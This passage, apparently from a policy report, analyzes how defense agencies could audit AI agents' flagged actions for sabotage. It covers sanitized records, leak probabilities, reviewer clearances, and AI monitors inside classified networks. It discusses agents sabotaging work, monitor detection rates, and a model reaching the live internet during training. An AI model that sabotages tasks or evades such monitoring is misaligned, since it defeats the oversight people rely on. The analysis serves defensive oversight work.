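A sanitizer could make the same mistake with the radar. Suppose an agent makes the same 15 °C change three times, and the sanitizer describes it as an increase of 10 to 20 °C, then 14 to 24 °C, then 6 to 16 °C. Each range is accurate, but a reader who realizes the changes are the same can work out that the increase is between 14 and 16 °C. The sanitizer should therefore use the same fixed bands, such as 10 to 20 °C, in every record. Changing the placeholders for names between cases doesn't cause this problem, because a label such as HOST-1 contains no information about the name it replaces.

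### Why the rule on compilations fits audits badly

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 lets agencies classify a compilation when its items reveal a secret only in combination.

As worded, the rule covers only unclassified items. The radar record is still Secret after sanitizing, and many Secret records could together reveal something Top Secret. Officials can presumably classify the combined fact at the higher level under the ordinary rules, but section 1.7(e) contains no guidance on when to do so.

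Classification experts have long disagreed about whether a compilation of unclassified items should ever be classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification policy, argues that merely collecting unclassified items should never make them classified. An adversary who can get the items can combine them without help, so the government should protect at least one essential item instead. The Defense Department has held that unusual combinations may need classification. The chapter illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The rule leaves unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or 499, would be classified.

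The closest precedent for a steady flow of audit records is 1959 guidance from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear weapons program. It covered production, processing and shipping records, each of which revealed only a small quantity, though enough of them together would reveal an important total. The commission solved this by giving some of the records a higher classification, so that nobody could collect enough of them at the lower level to work out the total.

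An audit office could likewise keep some of the radar program's cases with fully cleared reviewers, but someone would have to decide how many records are too many. According to the chapter, settling this kind of question is an original classification decision, which ordinary sanitizers have no authority to make.

Audit records are also harder to control than a deliberately compiled report. They arrive one at a time over months, and different people may approve them. There is no combined document for an official to check, because the records are combined only in a reviewer's memory. After reading 60 sanitized records from the radar program, the engineer might have a good idea of how often the cooling system fails and how much maintenance the site does before a mission, even if no single record reveals this.

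### Redactions that fail

Sometimes a secret leaks because nobody removed it. On January 30, 2026, the Justice Department released more than three million pages of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A law required it to publish them while protecting his victims' privacy. According to The Independent's *Epstein files rife with uncensored nudes and victims names, despite redaction efforts*, reporters from the Associated Press and other news organizations found victims' names and faces, bank account numbers and social security numbers in the files. Some police reports that named victims had no redactions.

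One release can evidently remove both too much and too little. Lawyers for some of Epstein's victims accused the Justice Department of exposing nearly 100 victims, while it blacked out the names of people who may have helped him and some of the statements that victims made to the FBI. *Justice Department under scrutiny for revealing victim info and concealing possible enablers* (Herb, Lee and Robertson, 2026) quotes an official who said that the department had redacted only the names of female victims, some of whom later became participants.

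The department blamed technical and human errors, took down many of the files and began republishing corrected versions. The law had allowed only 30 days, and the department missed that deadline even after pulling hundreds of lawyers from other work. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, put the mistakes at 0.002%, according to The New Republic's *Trump Official Shrugs Off Epstein Victims’ Fury Over Redaction Fail*. If he meant 0.002% of the pages, that would be about 60 pages, which could easily contain 100 names.

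The missed details in these examples were visible on the page, so stripping hidden data from the files would not have removed them. Audit offices can recall a faulty record much more easily than the Justice Department can, because their records go to a few known reviewers on a classified network rather than onto the internet.

### More readers, more chances of betrayal

Every additional reviewer is another person who could deliberately leak what they read. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of American government files. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts the total at more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. A court-martial later convicted Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with authorized network access, of giving classified files to WikiLeaks.

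There appears to be no public figure for how often people with clearances leak secrets. Known cases give only a minimum, because some leakers are never caught. For a rough estimate, suppose investigators caught five leakers in a year among the roughly 2.3 million people whose jobs require access to classified information, or about two per million. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the chance that at least one of 50 reviewers leaked something in a given year would be only about 1%.

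Judging by those invented figures, how many records each reviewer can open seems to matter more than how many reviewers there are. Manning's case was so damaging because one person could copy hundreds of thousands of files. Even a malicious reviewer who can open only 20 sanitized records can do much less harm.

### The chance of at least one leak

If each record leaks with probability *p*, it stays safe with probability 1 − *p*. If the records are independent, all *n* of them stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

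P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance that one record leaks | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any leak in 1,000 records below 5%, a sanitizer would have to leak secrets in fewer than one in about 19,500 records. Nobody knows the leak rate, *p*, for agents' records, and the available figures vary widely. At Blanche's rate of 0.002% per page, 1,000 one-page records would have about a 2% chance of at least one leak. At the 3.4% that Wen and Li found for real interviews, just 20 records would have a 50% chance. Unchecked models would probably be worse, given how many sensitive facts they left in the RedacBench texts.

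It would also take a lot of testing to show that *p*, the chance that a sanitized record leaks a secret, is very low. Suppose experts attack 1,000 sanitized records and recover no secrets. At the 95% confidence level, *p* could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate the next 1,000 records would have a 95% chance of containing at least one leak.

The formula assumes that a leak in one record doesn't affect the chance of a leak in another. This is false for records from the same program, partly because software repeats its mistakes. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a sanitizer's rule for host names is wrong, and the sanitizer applies that rule to 1,000 records, the chance of at least one leak is 0.1%, not the 63% the formula gives. But if the rule is wrong, all 1,000 records leak. The average number of leaking records is one whether or not the leaks are independent.

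Aggregation has the opposite effect. If an engineer needs three records to work out a secret, each could have a *p* of zero on its own. The formula would then give no chance of a leak, however many records the engineer read.

The damage from a leak also depends on how the records are related. A leak in one of 1,000 records from unrelated programs would expose one program, but if all 1,000 came from the radar program, a single overlooked site name could reveal the location behind every other record. An audit office should therefore estimate the risk for each program and each reader, and treat the 63% figure only as a warning that small error rates matter at large volumes.

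### Limits on exposure and what they cost

An audit office can limit how much each reviewer sees, and when and where they see it. The table gives the likely effect of five such limits. These effects are inferred, because nobody seems to have tested the limits on audits of AI agents.

| Limit | Outside knowledge | Aggregation | Faulty redaction | Disloyal reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on records per reviewer | Little effect | Strong effect | Fewer mistakes reach each person | Less to betray |
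| Rotation between programs | Less time to learn about a program | Strong effect | Little effect | Less from each program, but more people see it |
| Delay | Helps with short-lived secrets | Helps with short-lived secrets | More time to catch mistakes | Helps with short-lived secrets |
| Access logs | Little effect | Show what each person has seen | Show who read a faulty record | Deter leaks and help investigators |
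| Secure rooms | Prevent web searches during review | Prevent people from building a collection | Make records easier to recall | Prevent bulk copying |

A cap on how many records each reviewer sees should apply to each program separately, because 50 records about one radar reveal more than 50 about unrelated systems. With 1,000 records and a cap of 50, the office would need at least 20 reviewers. If each reviewer is equally likely to leak everything they read, splitting the records among 20 people doesn't change the average number leaked, because each person has a twentieth as many to leak. But it prevents any one person from leaking all the records and makes it harder to piece together secrets by combining them.

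A loose cap may not help much. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured how many protected details AI agents disclosed to an observer over 20 turns of conversation. The average rose from 0.02 after one turn to 0.32 after 20, but 60.5% of the disclosed details first came out in the second or third turn. A limit of ten turns would have prevented only about 22% of the disclosures, and a limit of three would have prevented a third. A cap is more useful when small clues add up, as they did for the Reddit users, than when whole details leak at once, as they did here, so it can't make up for careless sanitizing.

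Limiting how many records each researcher sees makes the audit harder because it hides links between records, as does using new placeholders for every case. If five researchers each see a fifth of the radar program's records, a fully cleared reviewer would have to look for patterns across the whole set.

A reviewer who rotates to another program every three months never learns what is normal for any of them, and Microsoft's programmers found unfamiliar code slower to review. Rotation also increases the number of people who know something about each program. It makes sense when a secret can be pieced together only from many records, but is counterproductive when one record may be enough to reveal it.

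Delaying a record's release can protect secrets that expire. The date of the radar's mission loses most of its value once the mission is over, but the radar's location and safe temperatures remain sensitive for years. If the office waited until after March 14 to release the record, the engineer could review it with less risk but could no longer prevent the radar from overheating during the mission. Delay is better suited to rechecking closed cases and measuring reviewers' accuracy than to urgent decisions.

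Access logs interfere least with the audit, but they can't stop a reviewer from remembering a secret, and they only help if somebody reads them. Reviewers who worry that curiosity will look suspicious might also open fewer related records than they should. The logs would need protection too, since a list of the records each person has opened could reveal how busy a program is.

The office could also use the logs to check each new record against what a reviewer has already seen. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested a similar idea on AI agents that each held part of a secret. For example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, another had the customers' purchases, and a third their insurance claims. A questioner who combined their answers could learn that a particular customer was worried about his heart. When the agents reasoned about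 what the questioner might already know and want, they blocked 89–97% of the harmful requests. However, the success rate for legitimate questions was 53–62%, compared with 65–76% under simpler precautions.

In a second defense, the agents shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer. This blocked 86 to 90% of harmful requests and let 66 to 70% of legitimate questions succeed. Patil and colleagues tested artificial scenarios, but an audit office should expect a similar trade-off. If it withholds records because of what reviewers already know, it will also withhold some they could have used safely.

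Secure rooms, where reviewers can't bring phones or take copies, are the best protection against someone like Manning. They also prevent a reviewer from looking up a clue on the web, although this doesn't remove the risk. Even without web access, three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified 15 to 28% of the people. Secure rooms can also reduce the number of available reviewers, which sanitizing is supposed to increase. An AI researcher in another city may not be able to travel for every case. The lack of web access can also make reviews harder, since the engineer couldn't consult public manuals that would help explain the alarm.

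### Whether most leaks would matter

One objection is that much classified information doesn't need protection. The Air Force has complained of frequent overclassification, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. Josh Wallin told Lawrence that the vast majority of information may not be sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. If each record had a 1 in 1,000 chance (*p*) of leaking a secret, but nine out of ten leaks were harmless, the chance of a harmful leak in 1,000 records would fall from 63% to about 10%.

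Under the executive order, officials must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified, and must choose the lower level if there is doubt about the level. When only a small part of a document is classified, officials should put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. An office that follows these rules would have less to sanitize.

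The reply is right that officials shouldn't treat every leaked detail as a disaster. But it doesn't help an approver decide about a particular record, because overclassified facts have the same markings as dangerous ones. Harmful leaks may also be concentrated in a few programs, so an average over all classified information could be badly wrong for the radar. And facts that are harmless alone can still reveal a secret when combined. Wallin also warned that faster declassification could make it easier for an adversary to piece a secret together this way.

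When information is overclassified, it is better to correct the classification guide than to tolerate careless sanitizing. If the radar's safe temperature doesn't need to be Top Secret, an official should openly lower its classification.

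## When sanitizing increases useful audit capacity

Sanitizing takes time from the same fully cleared people whose time it should save. If sanitizing a case takes them as long as judging it, the agency gains nothing. Nobody appears to have measured these times, or the relevant error rates, for AI agents, so the inputs below are illustrative, except those from a named source.

### Records covered per cleared hour

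Three quantities determine how much time sanitizing saves:

- *T*, the fully cleared time needed to review a full record
- *s*, the fully cleared time needed to sanitize a record and approve the result
- *e*, the share of sanitized cases that less-cleared reviewers escalate, each of which then takes *T*

Without sanitizing, every case costs *T*. With it, every case costs *s*, and a fraction *e* of them also cost *T*. The gain in records covered per fully cleared hour is therefore:

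*G* = *T* ÷ (*s* + *eT*)

The table assumes that a full review takes 30 minutes.

| Method | *s* | *e* | Cleared minutes per case | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review only | – | – | 30 | 1 |
| Sanitizing by hand | 20 minutes | 30% | 29 | 1.03 |
| Software drafts, a person quickly approves | 4 minutes | 30% | 13 | 2.3 |
| The same, with more escalation | 4 minutes | 60% | 22 | 1.4 |

Sanitizing by hand saves one minute per case, and a few records that are slow to sanitize would cancel that saving. *G* is above 1 only if sanitizing takes less time than the full reviews it avoids, or *s* < (1 − *e*)*T*. The sanitizer can spend up to 21 minutes per record if reviewers escalate 30% of cases, but only 12 if they escalate 60%.

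Even if sanitizing took no time, *G* couldn't exceed 1 ÷ *e*, which is 3.3 at 30% escalation. Once software has cut *s* to four minutes, halving the escalation rate would raise *G* to 3.5, slightly more than the 3.3 from eliminating the remaining four minutes.

### Whether four minutes is realistic

Some organizations have sped up similar work by this much. The College of Policing's *Auto-redaction of text for transfer to the Crown Prosecution Service* (2023) describes software that Bedfordshire Police, an English force, uses to redact case files for prosecutors. One officer finished a large spreadsheet in 30 minutes instead of four hours. The same eightfold speedup would cut 20 minutes of sanitizing to two and a half. But the force chose this example as a success story, and the software mainly detects personal data, which is easier to recognize than a military secret. In a pilot on more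 than 200 documents, the software identified sensitive information with 92% accuracy. If that means it missed 8%, an approver still has to search for that 8%.

Stehle and colleagues report that the State Department's cable project saved over 80% of the time that reviewers would have spent reading every cable. An 80% saving would cut *s* from 20 minutes to four. In May 2026 a department official told a panel that AI tools were already reviewing records faster and more consistently than a human team (Federal News Network, 2026). The official expected the cable workload to grow fivefold and saw no way to keep up without AI. But the cable project saved most of its time because people never read the cables that the model confidently declassified. An approver who has to read every sanitized record can't save time that way.

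Approval will probably account for most of *s*, since software can already draft quickly. Captain Hetrick's team built an agent for a World Cup security task force that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk. Reading is harder to speed up. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment on sensitivity review, people read about 260 words a minute with a classifier's help, so they could read a record of about 1,000 words in four minutes. That is more than enough time for the radar record but too little for many agents' logs.

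The Pentagon's classification pilot might eventually reduce *s* too, but the first small deployment isn't due until about April 2027. According to Lawrence, Josh Wallin, the think-tank analyst, questioned how short the pilot seemed.

### From records covered to sabotage caught

Covering more records doesn't always mean catching more sabotage, because less-cleared reviewers will close some of the sabotaged cases. Two more quantities matter:

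- *c*, the share of flagged actions that fully cleared reviewers could cover by reading only full records
- *d*, the share of sabotage that less-cleared reviewers escalate when they see a sanitized record of it

If the office picks cases at random, full review puts a share *c* of the sabotage in front of a fully cleared person. Tiered review covers a share *cG* of the cases, up to a maximum of all of them, and passes on a share *d* of the sabotage among them. So it catches more only if:

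min(1, *cG*) × *d* > *c*

A hypothetical office has 1,000 flagged actions a month, ten of which are sabotage. Software drafts the sanitized records, so *G* is 2.3, and less-cleared reviewers escalate 60% of the sabotage they see.

| | 200 cleared hours (*c* = 0.4) | 450 cleared hours (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by full review | 400 | 900 |
| Sabotage that reaches a fully cleared reviewer | 4 | 9 |
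| Cases covered by tiered review | 923 | 1,000 |
| Sabotage that reaches a fully cleared reviewer | 5.5 | 6 |

Tiered review helps the office that is short of cleared reviewers' time but harms the larger office, which has nearly enough. The larger office would use only 217 of its 450 hours and could spend the rest rechecking closed cases. Rechecking would catch about 2.7 of the four sabotaged cases that the lower tier missed. That would raise the total caught to 8.7, still slightly fewer than with full review.

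The condition is equivalent to two simpler ones. The first is *d* > *c*, because tiered review can never pass on more than a share *d* of the sabotage unless the office rechecks closed cases. The other comes from the case in which *cG* is below 1. Then *c* cancels out, leaving *G* × *d* > 1, or:

*d* > *e* + *s* ÷ *T*

Less-cleared reviewers therefore have to escalate sabotage more often than cases in general, by enough to make up for the time spent sanitizing. If software does the sanitizing, they have to escalate more than 43% of the sabotage. If people do it by hand, the reviewers have to escalate more than 97%, which is unrealistic. Reviewers who escalated cases at random would escalate the same share of sabotage as of all cases (*d* = *e*), so the office would always do better without them.

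There are no public figures for *c* on defense networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Eubank as saying in October that all agent work there has a human in the loop, with people checking the agents daily. If those checks are thorough, *c* is close to 1 at the command and tiered review would probably catch less sabotage. That could change if the number of agents grows faster than the number of people checking them.

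### False alarms when sabotage is rare

The escalation rate depends on how common sabotage is among flagged actions (π) and on the share of harmless cases that reviewers escalate by mistake (*f*):

*e* = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*

If 1% of flagged actions are sabotage, perfect reviewers would escalate only 1% of cases, and *G* would be about 7. Reviewers who escalate 60% of the sabotage and 30% of the harmless cases escalate 30.3% of all cases. Nearly all of these are false alarms, so *e* is roughly equal to *f*. Removing context is likely to raise *f* as well, since careful reviewers should escalate the cases they can't judge.

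Reviewers can catch more sabotage by escalating on weaker suspicions, but this may not be worth the extra false alarms. The auditors who did little better than chance in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment rated their suspicion from 0 to 100%, so we can calculate the effect of different cutoffs. The table applies their results to an office in which *c* is 40%, *T* is 30 minutes, *s* is four minutes and 1% of flagged actions are sabotage.

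| Suspicion needed to escalate | Sabotage escalated | Harmless cases escalated | *G* | Sabotage that reaches a fully cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 2.2 | 46% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.2 | 38% |

Full review would catch 40%, so tiered review catches slightly more at the stricter cutoff and slightly less at the looser one. At the looser cutoff, reviewers recognize far more of the sabotage, but they escalate so many harmless cases that the office can cover only about half as many records.

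These figures are probably optimistic for sanitized records, since the auditors had full records, AI assistance and 90 minutes for each audit. After 30 minutes they were essentially guessing, though their improvement after that could have been luck. For simple cases such as the changed alarm, the figures might be too pessimistic. If difficult cases need far more than 30 minutes, sanitizing becomes more attractive, as long as *s* doesn't grow in proportion.

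### Assumptions that could reverse the result

An office wouldn't normally pick cases at random. If its monitor gives each flag a suspicion score, fully cleared reviewers can start with the most suspicious. If the top 40% of flags contain 70% of the sabotage, the 200-hour office would catch seven of the ten cases by full review alone. Tiered review couldn't match this, because less-cleared reviewers pass on only 60% of the sabotage and no cleared hours are left for rechecks. The office would do better to have fully cleared reviewers read the full records of the most suspicious flags, and to sanitize some of the others for less-cleared reviewers.

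The comparison may also be unfair to tiered review, because it assumes that a fully cleared reviewer is equally good at recognizing sabotage whether or not a less-cleared reviewer has seen the case first. A fully cleared reviewer who knows nothing about cooling systems might miss what the engineer would notice, and the engineer's notes would accompany the escalated case. If such notes raised the detection rate from 50% to 80%, the 450-hour office would recognize 48% of all sabotage through tiered review, compared with 45% through full review. This is the strongest argument for sanitizing, because the scheme would then add expertise as well as save time.

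But the formula for *G* leaves out several jobs that a careful scheme would give to fully cleared staff. The table adds them one at a time for the 200-hour office.

| Scheme | Cleared minutes per case | Cases covered | Sabotage that reaches a fully cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review only | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| Basic tiered review | 13 | 92% | 55% |
| With rechecks of 10% of closed cases | 15.1 | 79% | 51% |
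| Also with five-minute requests for missing facts in half the cases | 17.6 | 68% | 44% |
| Also with a fifth of all cases going straight to full review | 20.1 | 60% | 43% |

Most of the advantage disappears. The last row is calculated as if urgent cases were as likely to be sabotage as the rest, and the row above it as if the requested facts didn't help reviewers recognize any sabotage. Those facts are supplied to help reviewers, and if they do, tiered review would perform better than the table shows. An office could test whether they help by comparing verdicts before and after each answer.

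### Leaks as a cost

Tiered review also exposes records that full review would have kept on the Top Secret network. If each sanitized record leaks with probability *p*, an office that releases *n* of them should expect *np* leaking records. The benefit outweighs this cost if:

extra sabotage caught × harm avoided per case > *np* × average harm per leak

The 200-hour office catches about 1.5 more sabotaged cases a month by releasing 923 records. If a leak did as much harm as a missed act of sabotage, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 600 for the releases to be worthwhile. But most leaks would reach only loyal reviewers and do much less harm. If the average leak did a hundredth of the harm, the office could tolerate leaks in one of every six records.

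The break-even leak rate also depends on how common sabotage is. If one in 1,000 flagged actions is sabotage, instead of ten, sanitizing helps reviewers catch only a tenth as much additional sabotage, while the number of released records barely changes. The break-even rate would then be about 1 in 6,000, if leaks and missed sabotage are equally harmful. If fully cleared reviewers also recognized only half the sabotage that reached them, the rate would be half that. An office could save a good deal of cleared reviewers' time and still release secrets for almost no benefit.

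### Clearing more experts

In the basic example, *G* × *d* is about 1.4, so the 200-hour office would gain as much from tiered review as from 77 more cleared hours a month, which is about half of one full-time job. If a less-cleared reviewer spent 45 minutes on each sanitized record, tiered review would take roughly 690 hours of less-cleared time a month, or more than four full-time jobs. Requiring two reviewers to agree before closing a case would double that. The calculation of *G* treats this time as free and unlimited, but the office has to pay for it.

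The clearance itself is cheap by comparison. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2025) lists $6,240 for the investigation and decision behind a Top Secret clearance for Defense Department customers in fiscal 2027. Continuous vetting then costs about $95 a year. These prices exclude the expert's salary, a place in a secure room and any polygraph.

A few hundred more auditors would also add little to the government's workload. The agency conducted about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's identity crisis* (2026), so 300 auditors would have added 0.2%. The agency hopes to speed up the process further with AI that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a person. An official described checks going from "months to hours," according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance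 agency says* (2026).

That is far from typical of the whole process, which took 148 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases in early 2026, against the Performance Accountability Council's target of 75. This was down from the 206 days that GAO reported for early 2025, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. GAO found that times for initial Top Secret clearances rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025, so the improvement is recent.

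Some people can start sooner. The council's figures show preliminary decisions on high-tier applicants taking 24 days, although permission to start work is different from permission to read a Top Secret record. The government can also grant interim access when it considers a job urgent. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret clearances for up to six months so that officials could begin work during their investigations. The risk of interim access is that the investigation may never be finished. One aide reportedly worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

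Outside experts are harder to clear than these averages suggest. Polygraph backlogs and complex cases leave many Top Secret applicants waiting six months to a year or longer, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). An AI company also needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the company can't nominate itself, so a government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific contract. The company then has to disclose its ownership and foreign interests. A start-up with foreign investors may find this difficult, and a university researcher may not want a clearance.

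Clearing more experts is therefore the better choice if an agency can predict its needs a year ahead and the same few programs produce most of the flagged actions. It works less well if each case needs a different specialist, because an agency that reviews a radar alarm one month and a payroll database the next can't clear an expert in every field.

### Recalling people who are eligible but have no access

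Experts who have already passed the vetting could start much sooner. According to Performance Accountability Council figures, the Department of War takes up to two days to accept a currently vetted person who moves to a new organization at the same or a lower level. More than 3 million people are eligible for access but don't have it, and if one in 10,000 of them had the right skills, there would be about 300 auditors. A writer for ClearanceJobs advocates a "Clearance Ready Reserve", which would keep in touch with people who leave cleared jobs so that agencies could bring them back quickly.

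Such a reserve might suit auditing well because reviewing flagged actions consists of short tasks. A retired radar engineer could perhaps work two days a month from a secure room near home. Agencies could also use the reserve when flags suddenly increase, for example after they replace the models on a network and the monitor starts producing unfamiliar alarms.

The two-day figure covers only a transfer of existing trust. It doesn't include finding the person, getting approval for a compartment or raising a Secret clearance to Top Secret. Someone who has left government service may need a separate process to re-establish trust. The council's shared records system was due to support that process by September 2026. Eligibility also lapses eventually, and the people who left longest ago are the least likely to have worked with AI agents.

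The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but an agency could measure the real figure fairly cheaply by surveying eligible people about their skills. If the survey found even a few dozen suitable people, recalling them would probably be a better first step than building a sanitizing system, because they could read full records without any new information leaving the classified network.

### AI reviewers inside the classified network

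An AI model that runs on the classified network can read the full record, so nobody has to sanitize it. This reduces *s* to zero, so *G* becomes 1 ÷ *e* and the break-even condition becomes *d* > *e*, which means the model only has to do better than chance. If it matched the less-cleared reviewers by escalating 60% of sabotaged cases and 30% of all cases, the 200-hour office could handle every flag and have 50 hours left for rechecks. About 6.6 of the ten sabotaged cases would reach a fully cleared reviewer, compared with 5.5 under tiered review and four under full review alone.

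The model might also be the better auditor. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.74 and 0.73 at telling sabotaged research from honest research, compared with 0.59 for people. Fable 5.1 scored 37% and Astra 33% at identifying exactly what was wrong, compared with 22% for people, with half credit for partial answers. The people could run experiments, while the models did not. The differences weren't statistically significant, but an AI reviewer that is about as good as people is still useful if it can read every record.

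*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says OpenAI already reviews its own agents with a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. When a model reached the live internet during training in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that an earlier version read tens of millions of coding agents' records in five months and left about 1,000 moderate alerts for people. No defense office could sanitize tens of millions of records, even at four minutes each.

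But a small number of alerts doesn't show that a monitor misses little. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* cites an Army adviser who said the Army's monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. That could be a rough value for *d*, but it can't be used to calculate *G* without a false-alarm rate. The platform also looks for attacks on the Army's networks, which may be easier to recognize than an agent misusing its legitimate access.

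Even with their findings combined, the people and models in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment did not fully identify 13 of the 33 ways the researcher had sabotaged the projects. An agency would also need people to test the AI reviewer with planted cases, even if the reviewer and the agent came from different developers.

A reviewer that reads records from many compartments also creates a security problem. In a hypothetical example reported by MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described an AI system that could work out which units will soon be vulnerable by combining maintenance schedules, supplies and deployment plans, even though no single document contains that assessment. An AI reviewer's notes on the radar might likewise be more sensitive than the record itself, so an agency might have to run a separate reviewer for each compartment.

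Rules on human approval may limit how many cases an AI reviewer can close. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction, effective September 8, 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. The instruction covers software development, so it may not apply to an agent that changes an alarm setting. If the department extended this requirement to agents' actions, an AI reviewer could advise on the radar case but not close it. The cooling engineer is a person and might satisfy such a rule, but approving a change without seeing the temperatures would do little to serve the rule's purpose.

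The office could also combine the two methods. An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 full records and escalate 300. If the fully cleared reviewers lacked the expertise to judge 30 of those, the office could sanitize only those 30 and send each to a suitable specialist with a specific question. At 20 minutes each, sanitizing them by hand would take ten hours of cleared staff time a month, compared with about 62 hours for approving 923 software-drafted records. The office would also release about a thirtieth as many records. A fully cleared reviewer would still decide each case, so a specialist who lacked a crucial fact could say so without having to close the case.
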